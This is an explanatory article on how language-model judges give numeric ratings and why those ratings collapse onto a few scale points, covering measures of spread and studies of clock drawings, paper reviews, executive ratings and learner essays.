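# Direct numeric rating by language models and distribution-preserving scoring: why ratings collapse onto a few scale points

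## How a language model gives a score, and what collapse means

Direct numeric rating means asking a language model to score something with a number, usually on a short fixed scale such as 1 to 5. A model used this way is called a judge. Developers use judges to test chatbots and summarisation systems, education researchers are trying them as essay graders, and market researchers use them in place of survey respondents. They do so mostly to save money, since a judge can rate thousands of items that people would otherwise have to read one by one.

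Language models often use fewer points of a rating scale than human raters do for the same items. Where people use all five points, a model may use two or three, or give almost every item the same score. This is called collapse. In some studies the ratings cluster at the ends of the scale, and in others in the middle or near the top. Researchers have developed several scoring methods that keep more of the spread, commonly called distribution-preserving scoring. Whether ratings have a realistic spread must be judged separately from whether they give correct information about each item, because success at one is easily mistaken for success at the other.

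### From a prompt to a number

The prompt for a judge contains the text to assess, the quality to assess it for, the scale, and the required form of the answer. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 models rate 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) gave twelve judges the more elaborate marking scheme of the ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, which awards 0 to 200 points in steps of 40 on each of five competencies.

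A language model responds to such a prompt as it does to any other, by predicting text one token at a time. A token is the unit of text the model predicts: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a punctuation mark, a digit. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a number, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z(k) is the logit of token k, then

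P(k) = exp z(k) / Σ exp z(j),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. At the place in the answer where the score belongs, the digits of the scale normally hold most of the probability. Some of it may sit on tokens that are no score at all, such as the first word of an explanation. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, therefore divide the probability of each allowed score by the total for all allowed scores. What remains is a set of score probabilities for that one item. They also chose a scale of 1 to 9 over 1 to 10 for a mundane reason: some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, and then no single token stands for the top score.

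Suppose the score probabilities for some essay are 5 per cent for a 1, 15 for a 2, 35 for a 3, 30 for a 4 and 15 for a 5. Somebody now has to get one number out of this. Greedy choice takes the likeliest token, here the 3, which is the modal score. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that the essay gets a 3 in about a third of runs and a 1 in one run out of twenty. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that most earlier work with judges relied on one of these two procedures. Either way the record shows a single digit, and the other probabilities are lost. Direct rating means this procedure: ask for one number, write it down. (An alternative is the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. For this essay it is 3.35.)

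A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at 0.5 the probability of a 3 in the example rises from 35 to 47 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely score approaches 100 per cent, which is why people also call greedy choice "temperature 0". *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured the effect on a small scale. A judge scored 30 chatbot responses for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. At each temperature, the average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the responses' true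 level of sycophancy. The responses were easy to rank, since they came from only three widely separated levels.

In practice, even greedy choice does not always give the same answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates, which measure how often a judge changes its verdict when asked the same question again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way a provider's servers batch requests probably cause the remaining flips.

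A judge can also return a number that isn't on the scale, and reports seldom say much about how they correct this. Sunkavalli's judges scored essays on a scale of 0, 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200. A rule fixed in advance moved any other number to the nearest value on the scale, or to the lower value if two were equally near. When one judge returned 100, which is halfway between 80 and 120, the rule changed the score to 80.

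### Scales with order but no fixed distances

A scale of 1 to 5 for coherence or politeness is ordinal, which means that its categories have an order but the distances between them may not be equal. Stevens (1946) gives the standard account in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An ordinal scale comes from ranking things, as with the hardness of minerals, and any relabelling that keeps the order works just as well. For example, the labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 carry the same information as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

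The steps between neighbouring options on a rating scale can be unequal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give the example of a survey with the options "completely disagree", "moderately disagree", "moderately agree" and "completely agree". A respondent may see the two kinds of disagreement as close together, but moderate disagreement and moderate agreement as far apart. Their model represents this with a hidden continuous opinion and a set of thresholds that divide it into categories. If the hidden opinions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the thresholds around category 2 are at −1 and +1, category 2 receives 68 per cent of all answers only because it is wide. When a set of ratings bunches on one number, a wide category may likewise be the reason.

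Averages can mislead when the steps between scale points are unequal. If one system's two answers both get a 3 and another system's get a 1 and a 5, both systems average 3. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its categories, so the top category could be relabeled 9, and the second system would then win with an average of 5 against 3. If the bottom category were relabeled −5, with the top category still at 5, the second system would lose with an average of 0. Stevens held that means and standard deviations are wrong on an ordinal scale to the extent that its intervals are unequal. Stevens did not want to ban them, though, because they lead to useful results in many cases, and nearly everyone who works with judges has used them too.

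### One item's probabilities and the ratings of a whole set

The word "distribution" does double duty in this literature, and the confusion is a costly one. Score probabilities belong to a single item. They express how the model divides its probability over 1 to 5 for this essay. The rating distribution belongs to a set of items and is a plain count: of all the essays, what share got a 1, what share a 2, and so on. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, write the count for a human survey as

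p(k) = (number of respondents who answered k) / N,

with N the number of respondents. For a judge, put items in place of respondents.

The score probabilities for each item can be narrow while the rating distribution across items is wide, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model rates a hundred essays and puts 99 per cent of its probability on a single score for each one. If each of the five scores is the favourite for twenty essays, the score probabilities are narrow but the rating distribution is even. Now suppose all hundred essays have the broad probabilities of the earlier example, with 35 per cent on the 3. Greedy choice gives every essay a 3, so the rating distribution collapses to one point even though no essay has narrow score probabilities. How much of the collapse in real judges happens this way has to be measured by experiment.

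Sampling would restore the spread, giving those same hundred essays about five 1s, fifteen 2s, thirty-five 3s, thirty 4s and fifteen 5s. But the probabilities were identical for every essay, so chance alone decides which essays get a 5, and the differences between scores contain no information about the essays.

### What counts as collapse

Ratings have collapsed when they use fewer scale points than the reference ratings of the same items. The comparison is necessary because a judge that gives every item a 4 or a 5 may be rating items that are all good. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (2026), a review of ratings in nursing, notes that a narrow spread in human raters' scores can likewise come from the raters' habits or from real similarity among the people they rate. A check of basic competence, for example, should give nearly everyone high marks.

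Whether a judge looks collapsed also depends on which human ratings it is compared with. Eight people who rate the same summary will disagree, and averaging and rounding their scores usually pulls the results towards the middle of the scale. The same judge can then look collapsed next to the individual ratings but normal next to the averages.

Checking whether a judge uses every scale point does little to detect collapse. Cong and colleagues found that their judges, as a panel, used all five categories, though with different frequencies than the human raters. A judge that gives ninety-six 3s and one each of the other four scores would also pass this check. The usual remedy is to calculate effective support, which counts scale points according to how often each is used. For this judge, it is 1.25.

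Human raters also bunch their scores on a few scale points, a habit psychologists call range restriction. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* analyses data in which two people who graded reports put about 85 to 90 per cent of their ratings into categories 3 and 4. Researchers have known about this habit for a century, and have known to distinguish it from leniency, the tendency to score too high across the board. In a history of rating errors, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) credit Kingsbury with listing both in 1922, with range restriction called "fear of making distinctions". Kneeland introduced the word "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931 for raters who concentrate on the low end.

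Jin and Eckes (2022) describe severity as a tendency to give scores that are lower on average than the quality of the performances warrants. Leniency is the opposite. Both concern where the ratings fall on the scale, while collapse concerns how spread out they are. Suppose people gave a set of items equal numbers of 1s and 2s, and a judge rated each item three points higher. Half of the judge's ratings would be 4s and half would be 5s. The judge would be extremely lenient, but its ratings would not have collapsed, because they would still use two scale points, as the people's did.

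In Sunkavalli's audit, the average scores of the twelve judges differed by up to 219 points on the exam's scale of 0 to 1000, yet each judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity can vary this much with little effect on correlation because a correlation does not change when a judge adds the same amount to every score.

The statistical model that Cong and colleagues fitted keeps the two ideas in different terms. For a summary of quality θ, the odds of a score of c + 1 against a score of c are

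log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c),

where ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the severity attached to the quality under assessment (high marks for coherence, say, may be harder to come by than for fluency), and τ(c) is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. A lenient rater has a low ρ, which makes every step upwards easier by the same amount. The use of the scale depends on the pattern of the τ values. If the lower steps are hard and the upper ones easy, ratings run to the two ends; with easy lower steps and hard upper ones they gather in the middle. Cong and colleagues estimated a single set of τ values for all the judges together, so their fit describes the panel's use of the scale and not any one judge's.

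In real data, leniency alone can produce collapse, because scales have ends. If ratings are spread evenly over 1 to 5 and each is raised by two points, with 5 as the ceiling, the result is 20 per cent 3s, 20 per cent 4s and 60 per cent 5s. The effective support drops from 5 to about 2.6.

Low accuracy is also different from collapse. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's score equals the reference score, and it can rise while the spread gets worse. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, studied models that return probabilities over a supplied list of answers without writing any text. In one experiment they gave the models three levels from a longer politeness scale and varied the spacing between them. From the closest to the widest spacing, the accuracy of JEV 1.13 rose from 38.2 to 43.6 per cent, but the share of items it placed in the middle level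 rose from 22.3 to 68.3 per cent, when the correct share was a third. At the widest spacing, the effective support of a small model, KEV-0.8B, matched the reference almost exactly, but its accuracy was 34.8 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

Heaping means that ratings cluster on particular numbers. On a scale of 0 to 100, these tend to be multiples of 5 or 10. On a shorter scale they can look arbitrary. When Licht and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Heaping this severe normally occurs together with collapse. But the two are distinct, because heaping describes where one set of ratings falls, without comparing it to another. If people and a judge both use only the eleven multiples of 10 from 0 to 100, and use them equally often, both sets of ratings are heaped, but the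 judge's have not collapsed relative to the people's.

### Four measures and two judges

Let p(k) be the share of items to which the judge gives score k, and q(k) the share in the reference ratings. Effective support starts from the entropy of the rating distribution,

H(p) = −Σ p(k) ln p(k),

which is 0 when all ratings fall on one score and grows as they spread out. Its exponential, exp H(p), is the effective support. If a judge uses m scores equally often, the effective support is exactly m; if it uses some of them rarely, they count for little. Gao and colleagues compare the judge with the reference through the absolute support deviation, in percentage points:

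D = 100 × |exp H(p) / exp H(q) − 1|.

Because D uses an absolute value, it is also positive when a judge spreads its ratings more widely than people do, so one has to check which support is smaller. Gao and colleagues set no threshold for collapse, which seems right because collapse comes in degrees. Their nine models had average D values between 26 and 40 points over 36 ordinal datasets.

Total variation distance compares the two distributions score by score:

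TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|.

It is the share of ratings that would have to change for the two distributions to match, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Kolmogorov–Smirnov similarity, or KS similarity, works with running totals. Let F(k) be the share of the judge's ratings at or below k, and G(k) the same for the reference. Then

KS similarity = 1 − max |F(k) − G(k)|,

with the maximum over all scores k. A value of 1 means identical distributions. Maier and colleagues use it because it takes the order of the scores into account, though they concede that it is technically improper for data with no measurable distance between the categories. The concession may be more than the formula requires. Running totals depend on the order of the categories and nothing else, so relabelling the scale 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 would not change the result.

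Suppose 20 per cent of human ratings fall on each score from 1 to 5, so their effective support is 5. Judge A gives half 1s and half 5s. Judge B gives only 3s. Judges C and D are variations on A.

| Judge | Ratings | Effective support | Support deviation (points) | Total variation | KS similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | half 1s, half 5s | 2 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | only 3s | 1 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
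| C | half 4s, half 5s | 2 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | half 2s, half 4s | 2 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For Judge A, the entropy is ln 2, so the effective support is 2 and D is 100 × |2/5 − 1| = 60. The shares of 1s and 5s are each 0.3 too high, and the shares of the three middle scores are each 0.2 too low. These differences add up to 1.2, half of which is 0.6. The running totals are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, compared with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the human ratings. The largest gap is 0.3, so the similarity is 0.7. For Judge B, the running total jumps from 0 to 1 at the score of 3, and the largest gap is 0.4. The average rating is 3 for both judges and for the people, so comparing averages would not reveal any of these differences.

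Judges A, C and D have the same effective support, as would any judge that used two scores equally often, because the measure depends on how many scores are in use, not which ones. A deviation of zero is therefore weak evidence of a good match. For example, the lenient judge above, which gave 4s and 5s where people gave 1s and 2s, has a deviation of 0, a total variation of 1 and a KS similarity of 0.

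Total variation detects a wrong choice of scores, but a rating one step off counts the same as a rating four steps off, so A, C and D all get 0.6. KS similarity separates these three and is lowest for C, because all of C's ratings are at the top of the scale. But on a five-point scale, KS similarity can be high even when a judge leaves most of the scale unused. Judge D uses only two of the five points and still scores 0.8, because 2 and 4 are close to every other point on the scale, which keeps the running totals close to the human ones.

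All four measures use only the two rating distributions, so they don't take into account which judge score goes with which human score. Suppose there are a hundred items, twenty at each human score. Judge A might give 1s to the fifty worst items and 5s to the fifty best, which would match the human score on forty items. It might also do the opposite and match on none. Its row in the table would be the same in both cases. A fifth judge might reverse the human scale, giving a 5 to every item that people gave a 1, a 4 to every 2, and so on. Its effective support would be 5, its support deviation and total variation would be 0, and its KS similarity would be a perfect 1. Yet it would agree with people only on the twenty items they gave a 3, the same number as Judge B, which gives everything a 3.

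## Where ratings pile up: the ends, the middle or the top

Ratings collapse onto different parts of the scale depending on the dataset. In the broadest study, Gao and colleagues tested nine models on 36 datasets with ordinal scales. Almost every model used too few scale points on almost every dataset, but the most frequent score was low on some datasets, in the middle on others and high on a few.

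### Nine models and 36 scales

The nine models are direct-decision models. Each receives a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, then returns a probability for each answer and picks the most likely one, without writing any text. JEV 1.13 is a commercial system from TypeSafe AI. The three KEV models and five StartLux models are open and have between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Since the models can only return scores on the list, badly formatted answers cannot distort the results.

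The 36 datasets include product reviews, student essays, toxic comments and machine translations, on scales of 3 to 14 levels. Gao and colleagues drew 5,000 items from each and balanced the levels as far as the data allowed, so that a pile-up in a model's ratings would not simply reflect one in the items. They also used four datasets with unordered categories, such as the subject areas of US Supreme Court cases.

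The models' effective support averaged 60 to 76 per cent of the reference on the ordinal datasets, depending on the model, and 87 to 102 per cent on the unordered ones. Each model fell short of the reference on at least 35 of the 36 ordinal datasets. One of the worst cases was a dataset with 14 levels of toxicity, each holding about 7 per cent of the items. JEV put 66.2 per cent of the items on the lowest level, and its effective support was about 3.5 levels.

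The contrast suggests that ordered scales make answers pile up, but the ordinal tasks were also much harder. The models chose the right answer for 70 to 85 per cent of the unordered items and for only 29 to 38 per cent of the ordinal ones. A model that is nearly always right reproduces the reference distribution automatically. Difficulty may also make answers pile up when the categories have no order. On the one unordered task where a model did very badly, KEV-0.8B classified only 27.4 per cent of the court cases correctly and put 55 per cent of them under "Miscellaneous". Gao and colleagues accept that their contrast does not separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

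The direction of collapse was measured by which third of the scale contained a model's most frequent score on each dataset. For JEV, this was the lower third on 21 datasets, the middle third on 9 and the upper third on 6. For KEV-0.8B, the counts for the lower, middle and upper thirds were 15, 9 and 12, and for the largest StartLux model they were 16, 16 and 4.

These counts show that ratings do not always pile up in the same direction, but they probably understate pile-ups near the top. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, the lower third of a five-point scale contains 1 and 2, the middle third 3 and 4, and the upper third only 5. On the eleven datasets with five levels, a model that gives mostly 4s is therefore counted under the middle third. The counts also miss splits between the two ends, because a model that gives 40 per cent 1s and 35 per cent 5s is counted only under the lower third.

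### Changing the list of answers, and retraining

Models often favour an answer because of its place in a list. If a list always runs from low to high and a model favours the first entry, its ratings will pile up at the bottom. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated six of the ordinal tasks with the levels in random order. The support deviation, which measures how far a model's effective support is from the reference, fell for every model. For KEV-4B it fell from 44.7 to 26.1 points, but for JEV only from 35.0 to 29.7. List order therefore explains part of the collapse, more in some models than in others. The order also had a large effect on individual ratings. KEV-4B gave an item the same level under two random orders only 58 per cent of the time, although its accuracy barely changed.

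The number of levels mattered more. For this experiment, Gao and colleagues took 1,400 items from each of three datasets with continuous scores and divided the scores into 2 to 14 levels, with about the same number of items in each level. JEV's support deviation was 4.1 points with two levels and 45.6 with 14, so it effectively used only seven or eight of the 14. For all nine models, support deviation was higher with 14 levels than with two, by 14 to 51 points.

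The size of the effect depended on how the scale was divided. KEV-9B's deviation rose from 3.9 to 25.1 points when each level covered an equal number of items, but only from 4.4 to 8.6 points when each level covered an equal range of scores. A long list of options does not cause collapse by itself. JEV sorted encyclopedia entries into as many as 14 unordered classes with a deviation below 0.4 points, though it made almost no errors on that task.

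The score probabilities changed much less than the ratings. Averaged over all items, the probabilities from KEV-4B and KEV-9B stayed almost evenly spread over the whole scale, however many levels it had. But the most likely level's lead over the second most likely shrank from 50 points or more to between 4 and 6. If the same level leads on most items, even by a few points, the final ratings will consist mostly of that level.

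In the spacing experiment, wider gaps between the levels generally made the models more accurate, but their effect on collapse was inconsistent. An item at level 5 of a nine-level scale might appear with levels 4, 5 and 6 as the options, or with 2, 5 and 8. If fine scales cause collapse because neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart, wider gaps should reduce it. For translation ratings, JEV's support deviation fell from 23.8 to 13.2 points as the gaps widened, but StartLux-4B's rose from 15.0 to 26.8 on the same items, even though its accuracy improved by four points. As the earlier example of JEV's politeness ratings showed, a model can get more items right while giving the middle option far too often.

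Retraining worked best. Gao and colleagues picked eight datasets on which KEV-0.8B had collapsed badly and used 4,000 labelled examples from each to train a small set of added weights in KEV-0.8B and KEV-4B. The training also rewarded varied answers and penalised large departures from the original model. On new items from the same eight datasets, the deviation fell from 52.6 to 13.2 points for the smaller model and from 53.6 to 14.4 for the larger. Accuracy also rose, by 13.0 and 15.3 points, so the models were not just varying their answers more.

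The improvement carried over poorly to other scales. On the 28 ordinal datasets left out of training, the larger model's deviation fell from 26.8 to 21.3 points, but the smaller model's rose from 25.0 to 29.9. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference between the two may be partly luck. Still, the results suggest that the models mostly learned how people had used those eight scales and learned much less about how to use a scale in general.

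### Towards the middle: clock drawings

Clinicians use clock drawings as a quick check for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and the clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and three other models score 597 of these drawings, about a hundred for each human score. GPT-5 did best, coming within one point of the human score on 92 per cent of drawings, about as often as an image model trained for the task.

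This figure counts one-point errors as successes, which obscures what happened at the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had given a 0. Of the hundred drawings that people had given a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. The scores it gave more often than people did were 1 and 4, so its ratings had moved inwards from the ends without piling up at the exact centre.

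Any rater who makes mistakes will show some of this pattern, because a mistake about a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be too high. The trained image model is therefore a useful comparison. It erred towards the centre on 25.6 per cent of drawings, compared with 34.0 per cent for GPT-5. The gap is moderate, and when Zhang and colleagues fitted a line to each model's average score at each human score, the slopes differed by only about 0.05.

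GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 per cent of the drawings that people had scored 4 and to 22 per cent of those they had scored 5, so a clinician could not use its choice between 4 and 5 to tell which drawings people had thought better. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but gives too few extreme scores. They point out that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a human score of 4, so it was able to use the top score. This is weak evidence for their view, because if GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart and was only sparing with its 5s, most of those 5s would have gone to the better drawings. Giving more 5s would improve the spread at the top of the scale without adding any information.

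The argument fits the low end better. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, but to only two of those they had scored 1. When it gave a 0, it was nearly always right.

Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, but neither solved the problem. One change was to show GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level. The share of top drawings that received a 5 rose from 22 to 52 per cent, but the share of the worst drawings that received a 0 rose only from 35 to 41 per cent. The other change was to remove all medical language, in case it was making the model cautious. With that change, the share of top drawings that received a 5 fell to 5 per cent. GPT-5 also made the same kinds of error on 386 drawings from Thailand.

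### Towards the top: peer reviews and company heads

Language models' scores for scientific papers tend to cluster toward the top of the scale. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once with a shorter prompt and once with a longer one. One of the five, OpenReviewer, is a small model trained on real reviews.

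Human reviewers gave these papers a 6 most often, in 28 per cent of reviews, and an 8 in about 10 per cent. Their ratings had an effective support of 6.1. The table gives the corresponding values for the models, calculated from the rating shares that Żurawicki and colleagues report.

| Model | Most frequent score, shorter prompt | Effective support, shorter prompt | Most frequent score, longer prompt | Effective support, longer prompt |
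|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 (93%) | 1.3 | 8 (59%) | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 (57%) | 2.6 | 6 (37%) | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 (52%) | 3.0 | 8 (44%) | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 (34%) | 5.2 | 6 (32%) | 5.9 |
| OpenReviewer | 6 (32%) | 5.8 | 6 (30%) | 5.9 |

The prompt changed where the ratings piled up. With the shorter prompt, DeepSeek gave 93 per cent of papers an 8, which makes its score nearly useless for choosing between them. With the longer prompt, it still gave the same papers mostly 8s, but it gave 15 per cent of them a 2, a score that people used in about one in a hundred reviews. Qwen scored papers higher with the shorter prompt, giving 36 per cent of them a 9, compared with under 2 per cent with the longer prompt.

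GPT-5 and OpenReviewer came close to the human spread, so ratings do not have to collapse towards the top even in this task. With the longer prompt, OpenReviewer's rating distribution was closer to the human one, with a total variation distance of 0.05 against 0.11 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 agreed slightly better with the human reviewers about individual papers. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.36 for ICLR and 0.26 for NeurIPS, compared with 0.32 and 0.22 for OpenReviewer and 0.14 and 0.12 for DeepSeek. None of these values is high, but human reviewers agreed with each other no better than GPT-5 agreed with them.

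The conferences changed their rating scales over the five years in the sample, and NeurIPS switched to a scale of 1 to 6 in 2025. The combined figures mix several scales, so the exact effective supports deserve less weight than the large differences between models.

Ratings of people can collapse towards both the middle and the top. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate how well the heads of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had performed in 2024, giving it only each person's name and company. On an ordinary workplace scale, where 3 meant "meets expectations", about 60 per cent received a 3 and almost nobody received a 1.

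A 3 is a sensible guess about someone the model knows little about, because it can never be far wrong. That may explain the pile-up in the middle, but not why high scores far outnumbered low ones. To test this, Rilke and Sliwka replaced the labels with fifths of the distribution, so that a 5 meant the best 20 per cent of S&P 500 heads and a 1 meant the worst 20 per cent. Nobody knows exactly who belongs in each group, but each must contain a fifth of the people. GPT-5-mini put only 0.2 per cent of them, or one person in about 500, in the lowest fifth and 3.4 per cent in the next. The average rating was 3.57 instead of 3. Rating five people in one prompt raised the share in the lowest fifth to only 0.8 per cent, and the average rose further.

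The same model did much better when it had stronger evidence. Rilke and Sliwka next had GPT-5-mini write short job applications at five levels of quality and a separate run of the model rate them. On the workplace scale, its ratings were again skewed towards the top, and most of the worst applications received a 2 or a 3. When it rated five applications at a time on a scale where each point represented a fifth of the applications, it put about 20 per cent in each group, which was the correct share.

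This realistic spread did not make the ratings more accurate. When the model rated applications in groups of five, its ratings missed the intended quality by an average of 0.53 points on the scale of fifths and 0.51 on the workplace scale, where they were still too generous. Rating applications one at a time produced larger errors, averaging 0.68 points on the scale of fifths and 0.75 on the workplace scale.

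In a third experiment, GPT-5-mini rated workers who had transcribed text from hard-to-read images. The prompt gave the number of images a worker had got right out of ten on one page, along with the average and standard deviation for all workers. On the workplace scale, 56.5 per cent of workers still received a 3, presumably because the labels did not define "meeting expectations". On the scale of fifths, the surplus of 3s and of high scores disappeared, even though the model rated each worker separately. The evidence about each worker was the same both times, so the wording of the scale must have caused the pile-up in the middle.

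### Towards the bottom: learner essays

Judges can also rate too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two direct-decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All of them used rubrics, which are written criteria with a description of each level. On six of seven ordinal benchmarks, JEV and the three language models all gave lower ratings on average than people did.

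The gap was largest for 258 essays by learners of English, which two trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. When the two raters' scores were averaged and rounded, 36 per cent were 4s or 5s. For JEV and each of the language models, at most 4.2 per cent were. The raters gave a 1 in only 11 of their 3,096 individual ratings, while Luna gave a 1 in 376 of its 1,548.

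Rounding exaggerates the difference, because Rao and Callison-Burch rounded every half point up and nearly half of the human averages ended in a half. JEV's scores were 1.01 levels below the unrounded averages, compared with 1.25 below the rounded ones. About 25 per cent of the human raters' individual scores were 4s and 5s, which is a smaller share than in the rounded averages but still several times the judges' share.

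JEV's severity explains most of this. JEV matched the human score exactly on only 13.4 per cent of ratings. Adding one point to each of its ratings raised this to 50.4 per cent, close to the 51.4 per cent exact agreement between the two human raters. JEV was also good at ranking the essays. Its average correlation with the raters' mean scores was 0.48, about the same as the correlation between the raters themselves, although this comparison slightly favours JEV because the mean of two ratings is less noisy than a single rating.

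The ratings were also squeezed together. When human scores rose by one level, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level on average, depending on the judge. Adding a point to every rating would not fix this. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) likewise found that models' scores varied less than human scores on nearly every trait, even when the average score was about right.

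Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the trained raters followed conventions that the written criteria did not state. They proposed this after seeing the errors and did not test it by giving the judges example essays. Perplexity's Decider makes the explanation harder to assess. Given the same criteria, its better version matched the human scores on 51.0 per cent of ratings without any correction. Its success remains unexplained, but it may have learned similar conventions from the large collection of labelled tasks on which its developers trained it.

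### What the direction depends on

The clearest evidence comes from studies that changed only one thing. Changing the prompt turned DeepSeek's paper scores from a split between 2 and 8 into a solid block of 8s. Changing the scale's labels removed GPT-5-mini's surplus of 3s for the typists. Gao and colleagues' nine models had different balances of low, middle and high scores on the same 36 datasets. In the audit of Brazilian exam essays, Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale.

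Where ratings pile up also depends on the quality being rated. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), scores for political leaning gathered in the middle of the scale, while scores for sentiment gathered near both ends. The sentiment result is the closest any of these studies comes to a general collapse towards the extremes, but the human labels were only somewhat less polarised, so many of the texts probably were clearly positive or clearly negative. Llama's negativity ratings for campaign advertisements, mostly 1s and 8s, are a stronger example of a split, but they come from one model on one task.

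Some conditions seem to go with a particular direction. Ratings tend towards the middle when the model has little information or when the scale has a safe-sounding midpoint, as with the company heads; the 3s in Maier and colleagues' purchase surveys may be another example. They tend towards the top when the model assesses people's work and the prompt barely defines the scores. They tend towards the bottom when a judge applies a strict written rubric that human raters had learned to apply more generously. But each pattern comes from a handful of tasks, and the studies differ in model, scale and subject all at once.

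There are also clear exceptions. GPT-5's ratings of papers did not collapse towards the top, and the Decider scored learner essays about as generously as people did. Sunkavalli's judges differed widely in severity on the same exam essays, so the task alone is not enough to predict whether a judge will be harsh. There is strong evidence that collapse has no universal direction, but much weaker evidence on how to predict its direction for a new task. Finding that direction requires comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings on a sample of the actual items, using the same prompt and scale.

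## How choosing the likeliest score narrows the ratings

Recording only the likeliest score for each item is enough to collapse a judge's ratings onto a few scale points, even when the judge doesn't favour any particular number and spreads its probability broadly across the scores. The nine models that Gao and colleagues tested had broad probabilities on average.

### One rule, two pile-ups

Suppose a judge rates a large set of items from 1 to 5. For half of them, its probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 are 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. For the other half, these probabilities are reversed. The most likely score is 1 for every item in the first half and 5 for every item in the second, so greedy choice gives only 1s and 5s, even though the judge put half of its probability on 2, 3 and 4 for every item.

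In a second set, half of the items have probabilities of 5, 20, 40, 25 and 10 per cent for scores 1 to 5, and the other half have the same probabilities in reverse order. The most likely score for every item is 3, so greedy choice gives every item a 3, as it did for the hundred essays with identical probabilities.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, average probabilities | 25% | 17.5% | 15% | 17.5% | 25% | 4.9 |
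| First set, modal scores | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
| Second set, average probabilities | 7.5% | 22.5% | 40% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 4.2 |
| Second set, modal scores | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing the likeliest score sends the ratings to the ends of the scale in one case and to the middle in the other, depending on where each item's probabilities peak. Real items vary more than the items in these two cases, so real ratings usually pile up less completely. The arithmetic doesn't explain why a judge's probabilities peak where they do.

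Sampling one score per item would reproduce the average probabilities in the table, apart from chance variation. The expected scores are 2.05 and 3.95 in the first set and 3.15 and 2.85 in the second, where they preserve a small difference between the two halves that the modal scores lose.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that such losses are always possible. Take two items and two scores, m and a. For the first item, the judge puts probability 1 − ε₁ on m and ε₁ on a. For the second, it puts 1 − ε₂ on m and ε₂ on a. If ε₁ and ε₂ are different and both lie between 0 and 0.5, the modal score of both items is m. Their expected scores are m + ε₁(a − m) and m + ε₂(a − m), which differ by

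(ε₁ − ε₂)(a − m).

Neither factor is zero, so the expected scores always differ. With m = 4, a = 5 and probabilities of 10 and 40 per cent on the 5, both items have a modal score of 4, but their expected scores are 4.1 and 4.4. The modal score does not show this difference, or that the judge is less certain about the second item.

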